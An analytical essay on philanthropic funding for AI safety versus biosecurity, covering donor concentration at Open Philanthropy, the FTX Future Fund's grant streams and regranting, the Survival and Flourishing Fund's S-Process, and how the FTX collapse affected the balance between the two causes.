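# Donor concentration, the FTX collapse and the balance of funding between AI safety and biosecurity

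## Who funded AI safety and biosecurity before November 2022

AI safety covers technical research, policy work and field-building meant to reduce catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence. Biosecurity covers work to prevent or limit biological catastrophes, especially engineered pandemics. By 2022 most of the philanthropic money in both fields came from a handful of donors. The largest was Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The Future Fund was another large source for nine months in 2022. Its money came mainly from the fortune Sam Bankman-Fried had made at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and it ended when FTX went bankrupt in November 2022.

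The ratio of philanthropic funding for AI safety to philanthropic funding for biosecurity has risen. Observers disagree about whether a few donors chose this shift or followed a widely shared judgement, and about whether the loss of FTX's money hurt biosecurity more than AI safety.

### What the grants paid for

In April 2015 Open Philanthropy recommended $300,000 for the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense, a group of former US senators, cabinet members and officials preparing advice on biodefence policy. The panel needed about $570,000. By early February it had raised roughly $125,000 and had delayed its third meeting for lack of money. Open Philanthropy staff reasoned that governments spent a good deal on biosecurity while philanthropists spent little, so a modest grant might improve the use of much larger public sums. Open Philanthropy later gave the panel another $1.3 million.

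Other biosecurity grants went to individuals. In late 2021, the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller fund that makes many grants to individuals, gave one researcher $16,456 to visit Boston and work on the Nucleic Acid Observatory, a project to detect new pathogens through genetic sequencing. The fund's report for that period, *December 2021*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, also lists a similar AI safety grant of $19,020 for ten months of research in a machine learning group at Oxford.

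Open Philanthropy's first large AI safety grant was $1,186,000 to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that was running a competition for research proposals. Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction* dates the award to August 2015. Elon Musk had already put up about $6 million for the competition, which drew nearly 300 applicants. Howie Lempel, an Open Philanthropy program officer, read the applications with help from Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser and now head of the AI company Anthropic. They concluded that $6 million would leave good proposals unfunded. Open Philanthropy said it also wanted to keep academics from being discouraged by the first formal competition in a new field. The competition funded 37 projects, ranging from methods for teaching AI systems human preferences to a study of AI's economic effects.

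Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* programme covers natural as well as engineered pandemics, so any biosecurity total that uses this category includes some preparedness for natural pandemics. The programme had made more than 120 grants worth over $200 million by the time staff wrote its summary page.

### Why the two causes compete

Longtermist donors give to improve humanity's long-run future, in practice mostly by reducing the risk of catastrophe, so they can judge AI safety and biosecurity by the same standard. Berger's *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* defined the risks that interested Open Philanthropy as those bad enough to alter the very long-term course of events. An engineered pandemic and an AI system beyond human control could both qualify, so donors can compare how much a further dollar would do to prevent each. These donors set a funding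 bar, a minimum expected value per dollar, and apply it to everything they fund. If the budget is fixed, a strong batch of AI proposals also raises the bar for biosecurity grants.

In March 2015, Open Philanthropy staff ranked global catastrophic risks by importance, tractability (how much useful work was possible) and crowdedness (how much others were already doing). Biosecurity came first, and AI was in the next group, alongside geoengineering and geomagnetic storms. Staff thought biosecurity the most threatening risk on the list "with the possible exception of artificial intelligence", so the order reflected more than the size of the danger. Biosecurity was also the cause best suited to a full-time specialist, while nobody yet knew what opportunities Musk's money would leave for other funders in AI.

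By September, after the Future of Life Institute grant, Open Philanthropy had raised AI's priority. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who led the organisation, announced a larger "bet" on AI than on any other cause. *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* measured that bet mainly in senior staff time, which was scarcer than money. Open Philanthropy still expected to recommend at least $10 million in biosecurity grants that year. So in the early years, AI grants probably took more staff attention than money away from biosecurity.

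AI and pandemic work competed more directly for money at the smaller funds. The Long-Term Future Fund paid for both from a single pool, according to *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Linch, 2023).

### The funders and who could approve a grant

**Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures.** Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). The money came from technology companies. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and then the software firm Asana, according to Open Philanthropy's *Dustin Moskovitz* page. Good Ventures has no staff of its own. The couple have given away more than $5 billion through it, according to the introduction to Stanford PACS's 2026 interview with Tuna, *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*.

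At Open Philanthropy, a staff investigator, often the program officer for the cause, built the case for a grant over one to three months. Senior leaders then decided whether to recommend it to an outside funding partner, usually a donor-advised fund (a charitable account whose host has the final legal say) at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Open Philanthropy reported that its partners had made more than 99.5% of over 3,500 recommended grants, so the real decision evidently came before the formal one. The percentage does not measure how far Tuna and Moskovitz's wishes shaped what staff proposed. Both sat on the boards of Open Philanthropy's two main legal entities, according to its *Governance* page.

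Program officers had considerable freedom within their own cause. Toner's *Our Grantmaking So Far* describes a "50/40/10 rule". Senior staff had to understand and support at least half of an officer's grantmaking. For up to another 40%, they only had to be able to easily imagine agreeing if they knew more, and the officer could spend up to 10% with only basic checks. The rule covered choices within biosecurity or within AI, and did not let officers move money from one cause to the other.

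**The FTX Foundation and its Future Fund.** *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn 2022) lists several organizations through which Bankman-Fried gave, including the FTX Foundation, the Future Fund and a family foundation called Building a Stronger Future. It reports that the fortune behind them was at one point estimated at more than $22 billion. The Future Fund was the FTX Foundation's longtermist arm. Three of Bankman-Fried's colleagues, Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, also made major contributions to the foundation.

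Nick Beckstead, the chief executive, ran the fund with Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Will MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the resources it has. They found grants through an open call, their own searches and regrantors, people to whom the fund gave budgets to recommend grants at their own discretion. The open call drew about 1,700 applications.

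The FTX Future Fund (2022) planned to distribute at least $100 million in its first year, and its staff thought they could deploy up to $1 billion. They listed AI and biological risk among other interests and announced no split of funding between the two. In reply to a reader, a staff member said that the list was not in order of importance and that the team disagreed about the order. The team's main aim for 2022 was to test ways of giving money quickly and on a large scale.

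**The Survival and Flourishing Fund.** Most of this fund's money came from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype. Other donors joined some rounds. The fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, and the Casey and Family Foundation as donors.

The fund used a procedure it called the S-Process, in which several recommenders each estimated how much good an extra dollar would do at every applicant, and how quickly that value would fall as the applicant received more. The donor then made similar estimates about the recommenders, in effect rating how much to trust each one. Software combined the two sets of estimates into suggested grants. In the first round of 2022, Tallinn was the only donor, there were five recommenders, and Tallinn could adjust the result. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022)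 listed grants totaling about $8.6 million for that round. The largest, $1,274,000, went to Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory. 1Day Sooner, which advocates for volunteers in vaccine trials, received $500,000. The fund expected to distribute about $8 million in the second round, according to its *SFF-2022-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement*.

**The Long-Term Future Fund.** This fund collected donations from the public and from larger donors, and a small committee of fund managers assessed applications. By the end of 2021 its chair, Asya Bergal, expected small donors to be too few to support its work. According to Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (*April 2023*, 2023), about 45% of the fund's 2022 money came from Open Philanthropy, which also employed Bergal. The fund made its own grant decisions but was only partly a separate source of money, so adding its grants to those it received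 from Open Philanthropy counts some dollars twice.

Tallinn's two rounds and the Long-Term Future Fund's roughly $10 million of grants together came to less than $30 million for 2022, under a third of the minimum the Future Fund planned to give.

### From the first grants to the bankruptcy

- **March 2015:** Open Philanthropy ranks biosecurity first among catastrophic risks and puts AI in the next group.
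- **April and August 2015:** It recommends the biodefence panel grant, then the Future of Life Institute grant.
- **28 February 2022:** The Future Fund launches. Its first open call closes on 21 March.
- **1 September 2022:** The fund's stated total of grants awarded stands at $160 million.
- **10 November 2022:** The fund's staff resign. They write that the fund will probably be unable to honour many of its committed grants.
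- **11 November 2022:** FTX files for bankruptcy.

Accounts of when the FTX Future Fund team resigned differ by a day. Kahn placed the resignation on Friday, the day of the bankruptcy. *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022) placed it on Thursday. That story appeared early on Friday morning, so Thursday is the safer date.

### Four distinctions behind the figures

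**Awards and payments.** The $160 million was the total awarded, and awards are not always paid in full. Building a Stronger Future promised the news organisation ProPublica $5 million, partly for reporting on pandemic preparedness. ProPublica received a first instalment in February 2022, but the instalments due in 2023 and 2024 were on hold within days of the bankruptcy. Kahn reported that the Future Fund also offered $7.5 million to Our World in Data, a statistics website, whose trustees turned it down after their own checks. Totals awarded and paid differ even in ordinary times. Between January 2022 and April 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund recommended $13.0 million and paid $12.16 million. A grant approved in December may also not reach the recipient until the next calendar year.

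**Grants and investments.** A grant is a gift, while an investment buys a stake in a company and may bring the money back. Open Philanthropy and the Future Fund both allowed for both. Counting only grants leaves out investments, but adding the two together overstates what donors gave away. Companies can receive grants too, so a payment to a company is not necessarily an investment. For example, Open Philanthropy lists a $1 million biosecurity grant to Eradivir, a company developing an influenza drug.

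Asya Bergal's *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* reports 263 grants worth about $9.1 million for the year from March 2022. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's first round of 2022 had 32 listed grants worth nearly as much. Grants averaged about $35,000 at the first fund and $270,000 at the second, so counting grants would make the first look eight times as important. It would also exaggerate the importance of a cause that receives many small stipends.

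**Share and level.** A cause's level is the money it receives. Its share is that money as a fraction of the total for both causes, and the share falls whenever the cause grows more slowly than its rival. These invented figures give an example:

| | AI safety | Biosecurity | Biosecurity's share | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $60 million | $40 million | 40% | 1.5 to 1 |
| Year 2 | $150 million | $50 million | 25% | 3 to 1 |
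| Year 3 | $80 million | $40 million | 33% | 2 to 1 |

In Year 2 of this hypothetical example, biosecurity funding grows by $10 million, but its share of the total falls from 40% to 25% because AI safety funding grows much faster. In Year 3 a large donor disappears. Biosecurity loses $10 million, a fifth of its funding, but its share rises because AI safety loses nearly half of its funding.

Each cause's share also depends on how a funder categorizes its grants. Open Philanthropy listed a 2022 grant of $2.87 million for a technology policy fellowship under both biosecurity and AI. Crediting the full sum to each cause counts it twice, for a total of $5.7 million, while dividing it requires guessing the proportions. The Long-Term Future Fund's grants are even harder to sort. When a reader of its *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* asked for a breakdown by cause, the fund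 did not have a good one.

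## The view that a few donors decided the balance

On this view, money moved towards AI safety because a few people at Open Philanthropy came to think AI was the greater danger, and the couple behind Good Ventures backed them. The best evidence is from Karnofsky, one of those people, who wrote in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016) that Open Philanthropy had designed its process to put "major weight" on the views of individual leaders and program officers, including when it chose causes.

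In 2007, when Karnofsky first encountered the argument that advanced AI might pursue goals its makers never intended, he guessed that experts had good reasons for being unconcerned. By 2016 he had concluded that no academic field yet had the relevant expertise, so the experts' lack of concern proved little. He called his move from sceptic to advocate "a major factor" in Open Philanthropy's decision to take on AI, and he thought it right for personal views to shape priorities in this way. His account helps explain how AI became a cause, but it is less useful for judging how much money AI should then have received compared with biosecurity.

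The donors were slower than their staff to see AI safety as urgent. Tuna told Stanford PACS that for most of her time in philanthropy her heart was in global health. She was glad that colleagues worked on AI safety but did not fully share their urgency. She changed her mind because AI kept advancing and because she trusted the colleagues closest to the subject. So if a few people decided the balance, staff were among them from the start. Tuna and Moskovitz's largest contribution may have been letting those staff act on a belief the couple did not yet hold as strongly.

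### Where a decision could move money

Open Philanthropy chose causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability. Staff looked at many problems briefly, then studied the promising ones in more depth. Decisions at this stage could add or exclude a whole cause. Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016* reports that in 2015, after working on the Future of Life Institute grant, staff came to believe that AI, like biosecurity, could be suitable for a full-time hire.

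The next step was to divide capital between "worldviews", Open Philanthropy's term in January 2018 for sets of highly debatable beliefs that each favour a certain kind of giving. One gave great weight to the long-term future, another focused on helping people alive now, and a third also counted animals. Staff feared that a single measure of good done would send nearly all the money to one worldview, so they planned to give each its own "bucket" of capital. They expected to recommend at least half of the total for long-termist buckets. Staff would write down their preferred allocations and discuss their differences, but the funders of Good Ventures would make the final decision.

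AI safety and biosecurity both drew on the same long-termist funding, so a larger long-termist allocation did not in itself favour either. Beliefs about AI may even have helped biosecurity by increasing that allocation. Open Philanthropy argued that, if its views on AI were right, this was an unusually good time to influence the distant future, which was a reason to give more to long-termist work.

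Within that pool, the cause budgets mattered most. Leaders judged how good the opportunities in each cause were overall, set a fairly stable yearly budget for it and let specialists choose most of the grants. They did not try to compare every biosecurity grant with every AI grant, because the people who knew one field well seldom knew the other. They also preferred to spread large changes, especially cuts, over several years. A single budget decision could therefore move money between the two causes, but probably not all at once.

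Changes to the funding bar could also shift money between AI safety and biosecurity. After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy staff reset the bar for longtermist grants. They ranked nearly all the grants they had made in the previous 18 months, along with some made by FTX-linked funders, and checked how far down the list different budgets would reach. They relied heavily on intuition in choosing the final bar. Staff need a view on whether an AI grant does more good than a biosecurity grant to rank one against the other. If that view changes, a whole group of biosecurity grants can fall below the bar.

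Hiring works more slowly. A cause with no program officer to find projects and argue for them may struggle to spend its budget well.

In its early years, Open Philanthropy required both Tuna and Karnofsky to approve a grant as the final step. It deliberately kept the number of decision-makers small because a larger group would have had trouble following complicated cases. Either Tuna or Karnofsky could therefore veto a grant. But where a cause had a stable budget, a refusal would usually have freed money for another grant in the same cause, so vetoes probably affected the balance less than budgets did.

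In its review of 2022, Open Philanthropy announced a significant change in how it allocated grants across causes, so the 2018 plan is a better guide to the years before the change than to those after it.

### Equal marginal returns

Alexander Berger described the reasoning behind these budgets as "marginalist" in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Under this approach, each additional dollar should do about the same amount of good in every fund. If it would do more in one fund, money should move there until the returns are equal again.

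Returns in different fields become equal because they diminish as each field gets more money. A funder makes the best grants in a field first, so later grants do less good per dollar. In a rough illustration from Good Ventures' *Dividing Our Money Between Causes*, ten times as much money for a single cause might do only twice as much good.

An invented example shows how much can depend on one estimate. Suppose a donor has $100 million for AI safety and biosecurity, and that both causes follow Good Ventures' illustration. The good done by spending *x* dollars is then about *a* × *x*^0.3, where *a* stands for how much is at stake in the cause and how far money can help. The value of the next dollar is proportional to *a* × *x*^−0.7. Setting that value equal in the two causes gives:

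AI money ÷ biosecurity money = (*a* for AI ÷ *a* for biosecurity)^(1/0.7)

At first the donor thinks the two causes are equally promising and gives each $50 million. Then the donor comes to think AI risk is more likely and raises *a* for AI.

| *a* for AI, compared with biosecurity | AI safety | Biosecurity | Balance | Funding bar (first row = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | $50 million | $50 million | 1 to 1 | 1.0 |
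| Twice as high | $73 million | $27 million | 2.7 to 1 | 1.5 |
| Three times as high | $83 million | $17 million | 4.8 to 1 | 2.1 |

Doubling the estimate takes $23 million from biosecurity, almost half its budget, even though every biosecurity project is as good as before. The funding bar rises by about half, so projects that had narrowly cleared it no longer do.

The result depends on how quickly returns fall as a cause gets more money. A change in a donor's beliefs moves the most money when good projects are plentiful, because returns then fall slowly. If good projects were much scarcer in both causes, doubling a cause's money might cut the value of its next dollar to a quarter, and the same change of mind would move only about $9 million.

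Berger's own beliefs had shifted in the same direction as the figures in the table. He had spent most of his time at the organisation on global health, and was at first sceptical that AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. For several years he half expected AI progress to slow down. By March 2026 he saw continued fast progress as the default, and he wrote that people who expected powerful AI soon had made much more accurate predictions than he had.

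This shows that the person in charge revised the kind of estimate the method depends on, but not that the revision took money from biosecurity, and Berger did not link it to any cut there. He wrote that the organisation tried to equalise returns within causes and only "sometimes" across them. Nearly every fund had a higher budget for 2026, although some zero-sum choices remained, so biosecurity's share could fall without any cut in its funding.

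Estimates of return do not settle everything either. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) said that staff could typically offer outside donors grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grant. One reason was that Good Ventures declined some opportunities that staff thought outstanding; for example, some conservative AI policy groups might not suit it. Another was that policy groups often benefit from having a variety of funders, so a dollar from another donor can be worth more to them. The second reason fits the marginalist method fairly well. The first suggests that the donors' preferences affected funding independently of staff estimates, though in this case they kept AI spending lower.

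### What applicants propose and who is there to apply

A dominant funder can also affect the balance before anyone applies, because applicants know who has the money and have reason to propose what that funder wants.

Funders shape some proposals openly. Coefficient Giving's staff typically find most grantees themselves. Its *Grantmaking Process* says that internal discussion occasionally leads to substantial changes in a proposal, such as a narrower focus or money for a new hire. Ajeya Cotra, who ran Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety grantmaking from late 2023, described a more active role in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast. Cotra spoke of working with researchers to find the version of their idea that best served Cotra's own goals, and in effect creating the grant with them.

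Cotra also ran an unusually narrow call for proposals. It asked for tests of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks, as opposed to chatbots) and described the properties of a good test. The application form steered people towards harder, more realistic tasks. The call led to about $25 million in grants, so one grantmaker's view of what the field needed shaped a good deal of work.

Earlier grants were less directed. Cotra says that most technical AI safety grant decisions between 2015 and 2022 relied on rough signs that an applicant was a good researcher and cared about AI safety. That left researchers freer to choose their methods, but it still rewarded them for caring about the funder's cause.

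Berger warned against treating grantees "almost like subcontractors" and thought a simple cost-effectiveness bar left more room for their own knowledge. Yet he wanted staff to take charge of whole problems, and he praised Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who leads the biosecurity programme, for doing so. Snyder-Beattie's plan against engineered pandemics has four parts: protective equipment, buildings that keep pathogens out, detection systems that work for any pathogen, and rapid medical countermeasures. Biosecurity groups looking for money would probably have a better chance if their work fit one of these parts.

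All these examples concern choices within AI or within biosecurity. There is less evidence that applicants move from one cause to the other, but some projects could plausibly fit either. Open Philanthropy supported LAB-Bench, a set of tests that developers use to check AI models for biological risks, and counted it among its achievements in AI safety. A group with such a project has a reason to call it AI safety if the AI budget is growing faster. If many did so, the tilt toward AI safety would look larger in the records than it is in the work itself.

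Early grants have a longer-lasting effect because they help create the organisations and people who can use money later. Berger's main AI example is MATS, a programme that trains people for careers in AI safety. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to the project, then a side project of students linked to a Stanford group. The first cohort under the MATS name had five fellows, and the programme had no permanent full-time staff. By 2026 it was running several cohorts a year of around 100 people each, and by its own count more than 80% of its alumni worked full-time in AI safety and security. Berger disclosed that his wife had recently joined the programme's staff. Even without the 80% figure, the programme's growth means that many more people can now use AI safety grants.

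The Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense is a biosecurity counterpart. Open Philanthropy classed its first grant to the panel, of $300,000, with the Future of Life Institute grant, as support for something that a field conspicuously lacked. But the panel's purpose was to advise the government, so if it succeeded, it would be up to public agencies to fund much of the resulting work. MATS, by contrast, trains researchers, many of whom will want philanthropic grants or join groups that depend on them. Two early grants of similar size can therefore lead to very different demands on donors ten years later.

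If AI safety now has more fundable projects than biosecurity, a donor who follows the best opportunities will give more to AI safety. But some of those opportunities exist because the same donor paid for training several years earlier. An old judgement about AI can therefore keep affecting the balance of funding after the people who made it have left.

### Whether the Future Fund was a separate judgement

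In 2022 the Future Fund became a second very large source of money for AI safety and biosecurity. Its head, Nick Beckstead, had come from the first, Open Philanthropy, which announced in late 2014 that he would join it full time from the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that studied risks to humanity's survival. According to Cotra, everyone who had worked on Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety portfolio had left it by the time FTX collapsed, some of them for the FTX Foundation.

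The two funders also kept in touch, and in June 2022 the Future Fund's staff publicly thanked "colleagues at Open Philanthropy" among the people they had relied on extensively. They described the grants that staff had found themselves as a continuation of Beckstead's earlier work at Open Philanthropy, and had expected that other funders would have paid for most of the best ones anyway. The new fund evidently added less independent judgement than one might expect from its budget.

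However, people who shared a professional background could still divide money quite differently, and the fund did not simply copy Open Philanthropy's focus on AI. By that June it had put about $30 million into biological risk and recovery from catastrophes, and about $20 million into AI. The grants its own staff had found leaned further towards biology, with about $18 million for three biology projects and $5 million for one AI project, while its regrantors favoured AI.

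Those figures also support the view that a few people decided the balance. Three staff-led grants made up more than half of the fund's biological total. If the small team had chosen three AI projects of the same size instead, AI would have led by about $38 million to $12 million.

Shared advisers also create a risk that two funders may miss the same thing. For example, Open Philanthropy has admitted that its staff were slow to act on their view that better AI models had made technical safety research more worthwhile. In 2025 they were glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a smaller, independent funder, had already been funding some of this research. They described themselves and Good Ventures as a "concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy and asked for other donors to correct their blind spots.

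### Shortages of staff and projects

One can argue, however, that donors' beliefs mattered less than it seems, because money was rarely the main constraint. A funder who thinks AI safety is far more important than biosecurity may still be unable to spend much on it if there are few good projects, or nobody to assess them.

Good evidence from the early years supports this. Berger wrote that a lack of talent and strategic clarity at first held back Open Philanthropy's AI work. Staff shortages lasted longer. When Cotra took over technical AI safety, the portfolio had no leader. Cotra then chose to study one area closely, and acknowledged that a less thorough approach might have funded twice as much work across ten areas.

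But these limits are partly a matter of choice, because leaders could find more grantmaking capacity when they thought the need was urgent enough. After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy invited applications from people who had lost expected grants, and Cotra, who had never made a grant before, made 50 in about six weeks. The decisions were hurried, and Cotra disliked being unable to look closely at any of them.

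The growth of technical AI safety funding in 2025, from $46 million to $157 million across more than 200 grants, is harder to interpret. Berger explained that better AI models had made safety experiments more practical, leaving funding and talent as the main bottlenecks. The team published a detailed call for proposals and changed its approval process to move faster. A better supply of projects explains part of the increase, but leaders also decided to remove an obstacle they had created, at a time when they were paying more attention to the chance that powerful AI would arrive soon.

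A shortage of staff is also a poor explanation for a tilt towards AI unless the shortage was worse in biosecurity. Berger's account suggests it was worse in AI. Some of the people he hoped to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at AI companies, and he warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026 because grantmakers' time was scarce. If so, shortages probably kept the balance closer to even than leaders would have liked.

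The timing of budget changes can help separate the two explanations. If leaders' beliefs set the balance, budgets should change soon after leaders change their minds, even when the number of staff does not. If staffing set it, spending should rise after a new hire and fall after a departure, whatever leaders believe. Karnofsky's exit, which an editor's note to his *Update on Open Philanthropy Project* (2014) dates to April 2024, offers a rough test. Cotra recalled that the remaining leaders had less background in AI, but technical AI safety funding more than tripled the following year. The tilt therefore did not depend on Karnofsky alone, though it could still have depended on a small group, since Berger and Tuna had by then become more convinced themselves.

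Records of refused applications would be better evidence. If biosecurity officers turned down strong proposals because the funding bar had risen, the leaders' estimates were holding the field back. If they funded every strong proposal and had money left over, the constraint was a lack of projects. Open Philanthropy once hoped to publish the grants it rejected and why, but according to Cotra it gave up on this.

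## The view that donors followed a wider judgement about AI

On the opposite view, the tilt towards AI came from a wider change of opinion, not from a few donors. Many of the people who worked on catastrophic risks or advised funders about them had also come to think AI was the more urgent problem, partly because they expected powerful systems sooner. Open Philanthropy's leaders heard the same arguments and saw the same progress. If someone else had owned the Good Ventures fortune and taken advice from these people, the money would probably have moved the same way.

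If a few leaders created the tilt towards AI, letting more people decide how to spend a donor's money should weaken it. If those leaders merely shared a common opinion, a larger group should favour AI about as strongly, or more. Two funders came close to testing this. In 2022 the Future Fund gave budgets to more than 100 regrantors while its own staff continued to choose grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lets panels of recommenders divide money that comes mostly from Jaan Tallinn.

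### What regrantors and staff chose at the Future Fund

The regranting scheme began as a pilot with 20 people in late February 2022, and staff expanded it to more than 100 in early April. Each regrantor had between $100,000 and a few million dollars to give, and most budgets were near the bottom of that range. Staff checked each recommendation mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the effective altruism community, and usually answered within 72 hours. More than 50 other people, called grant recommenders, had no budget but could suggest grants through a short form, and staff gave their suggestions some deference. The fund set aside over $100 million for the trial, which was due to last about six months.

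Anyone could apply to the open call, but staff and their advisers chose the 4% of applications that received money. For grants made outside the open call, staff both found the projects and approved them.

The Future Fund (2022) published figures for all three streams at the end of June. The percentages below are shares of all the money in each stream, including money for other causes.

| | All grants and investments | AI | Biorisk and catastrophe recovery | Average for AI | Average for biorisk |
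|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 168, $31 million | 60, $11 million (35%) | 11, $1 million (3%) | $180,000 | $90,000 |
| Open call | 69, $27 million | 15, $5 million (19%) | 16, $12 million (44%) | $330,000 | $750,000 |
| Staff-led | 25, $73 million | 1, $5 million (7%) | 3, $18 million (25%) | $5 million | $6 million |
| Total | 262, $132 million | 76, $20 million (15%) | 30, $30 million (23%) | $260,000 | $1 million |

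The streams do not add up exactly to the totals because of rounding. The biorisk category is somewhat wider than biosecurity because it also covers recovery from other catastrophes.

Regrantors gave AI about 11 times as much as biorisk, while biorisk received more than three times as much as AI in staff-led grants. The regrantors' biorisk total is so small that, because of rounding, the first ratio could be as low as 7 to 1 or as high as 23 to 1, but regrantors clearly favoured AI.

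Judging by these figures, concentration appears to have supported biosecurity. The fund gave the two causes about $50 million in total. If all of it had followed the regrantors' split, biorisk would have received about $4 million instead of $30 million. The few people at the top of this fund leaned towards biology, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a few people at the top pushed AI on a wider group with other priorities.

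### How far the regrantors' choices can be trusted

Staff picked the regrantors, so they were not a sample of informed opinion. After choosing whom to invite, staff assigned people partly at random to the scheme with budgets or the scheme without. The fund did not publish a list of regrantors, so outsiders cannot tell how many of them already worked on AI. When a reader asked for a list, others replied that it would bring a flood of requests and flattery.

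The number of regrantors also overstates how many people decided where the money went. More than half had made no grants by June, while a few very active ones had spent their whole budgets and received more. Eleven regrants of at least $500,000 made up $23 million of the $31 million. The largest, $5 million, went to Ought, a group building a research assistant from language models, partly to study how people could supervise AI. The fund described this as alignment work (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), so the grant probably accounted for nearly half of the regrantors' AI money. Excluding it, they still gave about six times as much to AI as to biorisk.

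The number of grants depends less on a few large decisions, and by that measure regrantors favoured AI by 60 to 11. Small stipends inflate the AI count, since the scheme made more than 20 grants of $3,000 to $20,000 to university students, mostly for AI safety. But AI still leads by about 40 to 11 after subtracting 20 of these grants.

Regrantors had a reason to copy the staff's preferences, because the fund paid them partly according to whether it later chose to support the projects they had started. But if they had been guessing at what staff wanted, they would probably have backed more biology projects. Their support for AI is some evidence that the preference was their own.

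However, staff and regrantors may have disagreed less than the table suggests. Staff said they would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the regrants, by value, even without deferring much to regrantors, but they had not known about most of the projects. A regrantor who met AI researchers every week would naturally find AI projects, while staff, who could write cheques for millions, found vaccine companies. The scheme was also meant to fund projects that staff would miss, so some regrantors may have deliberately left biology to staff. Part of the gap between the two groups therefore reflects their different contacts, budgets and roles rather than their views on which cause was more important.

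Project costs also affect the balance of funding. An AI safety researcher can do useful work with a salary and some computing time, but developing a vaccine or diagnostic test takes a laboratory and often clinical trials. The Future Fund's public list includes a $3.6 million investment in a DNA vaccine platform and $1.55 million for a Boston University laboratory working on antibodies, both more than most regrantors could have paid.

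Small budgets are only a partial explanation, though, because some useful biosecurity work is cheap. One regrantor read a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by Braden Leach, a law student at Berkeley, and recommended $175,000 for Leach to work on biosecurity full time. Staff approved it within 24 hours, in time for Leach to turn down a law firm. The open call paid $140,000 for research on inactivating viruses with electromagnetic radiation. The scheme had enough unspent money to fund many more projects of this kind if regrantors had wanted them. Regrantors may have had trouble finding them, or staff may have turned some down as risky. Future Fund staff admitted that caution might have led them to miss some worthwhile grants.

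### One investment in a vaccine company

Biorisk's whole lead of $10 million equals a single investment, the $10 million that the fund put into HelixNano for early trials of a Covid-19 vaccine intended to work against all variants. The June update does not give the investment's category, but the staff-led totals leave little doubt that it was biorisk. Only two other categories had as much as $10 million. The "other" category consisted of a single $15 million grant, evidently the one to the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy. Effective altruism had $24 million, but about $14 million of that went to the Centre for Effective Altruism, and a further $10 million for a vaccine would have left almost nothing for the other eight grants in that category.

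Without HelixNano, AI and biorisk would each have had about $20 million. Funding HelixNano is also weak evidence that the fund preferred work on engineered pandemics, because a Covid vaccine serves ordinary pandemic preparedness at least as much. The money was an investment, so the fund might have recovered some of it.

The difference between staff and regrantors remains if HelixNano is excluded. Staff-led grants would still favour biorisk, by $8 million to $5 million, though the three remaining grants are too few to show a pattern. The open call is better evidence because it made 31 grants in the two causes, none of them to HelixNano. It gave biorisk $12 million and AI $5 million. The two causes received almost the same number of grants, but biorisk received more money because its grants were larger on average.

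The open call's result may reflect the quality of the proposals as much as any preference among staff. Staff had hoped the call would bring in projects they would not otherwise have considered. They said it did so in biosecurity, with proposals on protective equipment, sterilisation and the Biological Weapons Convention, but fell short in other areas. Staff with the same beliefs might have spent more on AI if they had received stronger AI proposals.

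The figures also leave out about $25 million of likely grants that were still pending in June. Staff were excited about two pending applications from Kevin Esvelt, who works on preventing pandemics, so the biological share could have risen before the fund closed.

### How wide the wider judgement was

The Future Fund hoped its open call would attract people from neighbouring fields, such as technology founders who had read about existential risk but had never applied for a grant. Few such people applied, and most of the applications that interested staff came from people already working in the fund's areas of interest or involved in the effective altruism movement. One reader objected that three weeks was too short for outsiders with full-time jobs to develop an idea. Another, who had some connection to the movement, did not hear of the fund until mid-April, after the call had closed.

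So the regrantors probably expressed the judgement of a fairly small community that Open Philanthropy had helped to build. They could sincerely favour AI and still hold that view partly because of Open Philanthropy's earlier choices. The regranting figures are good evidence that Future Fund staff did not impose the AI grants, but they cannot show what this community would have believed if Open Philanthropy had spent its first years on biosecurity instead.

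### A panel of twelve with one donor

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's more recent grants provide a much larger test of this view than its early rounds did. Longterm Wiki's *Survival and Flourishing Fund* puts the fund's grants since 2019 at more than $152 million. In *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*, Tallinn (2025) pledged at least $10 million for the 2025 round and called the fund's money "ridiculously contested". The round ended with $34.3 million in recommended grants, all from Tallinn.

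The round used the S-Process again. Twelve recommenders estimated the value of an extra dollar to each applicant, and Tallinn rated how far to trust each recommender. The recommenders revised their estimates during discussion, and the software simulated many ways of delegating the budget among the recommenders. As before, Tallinn could adjust the result.

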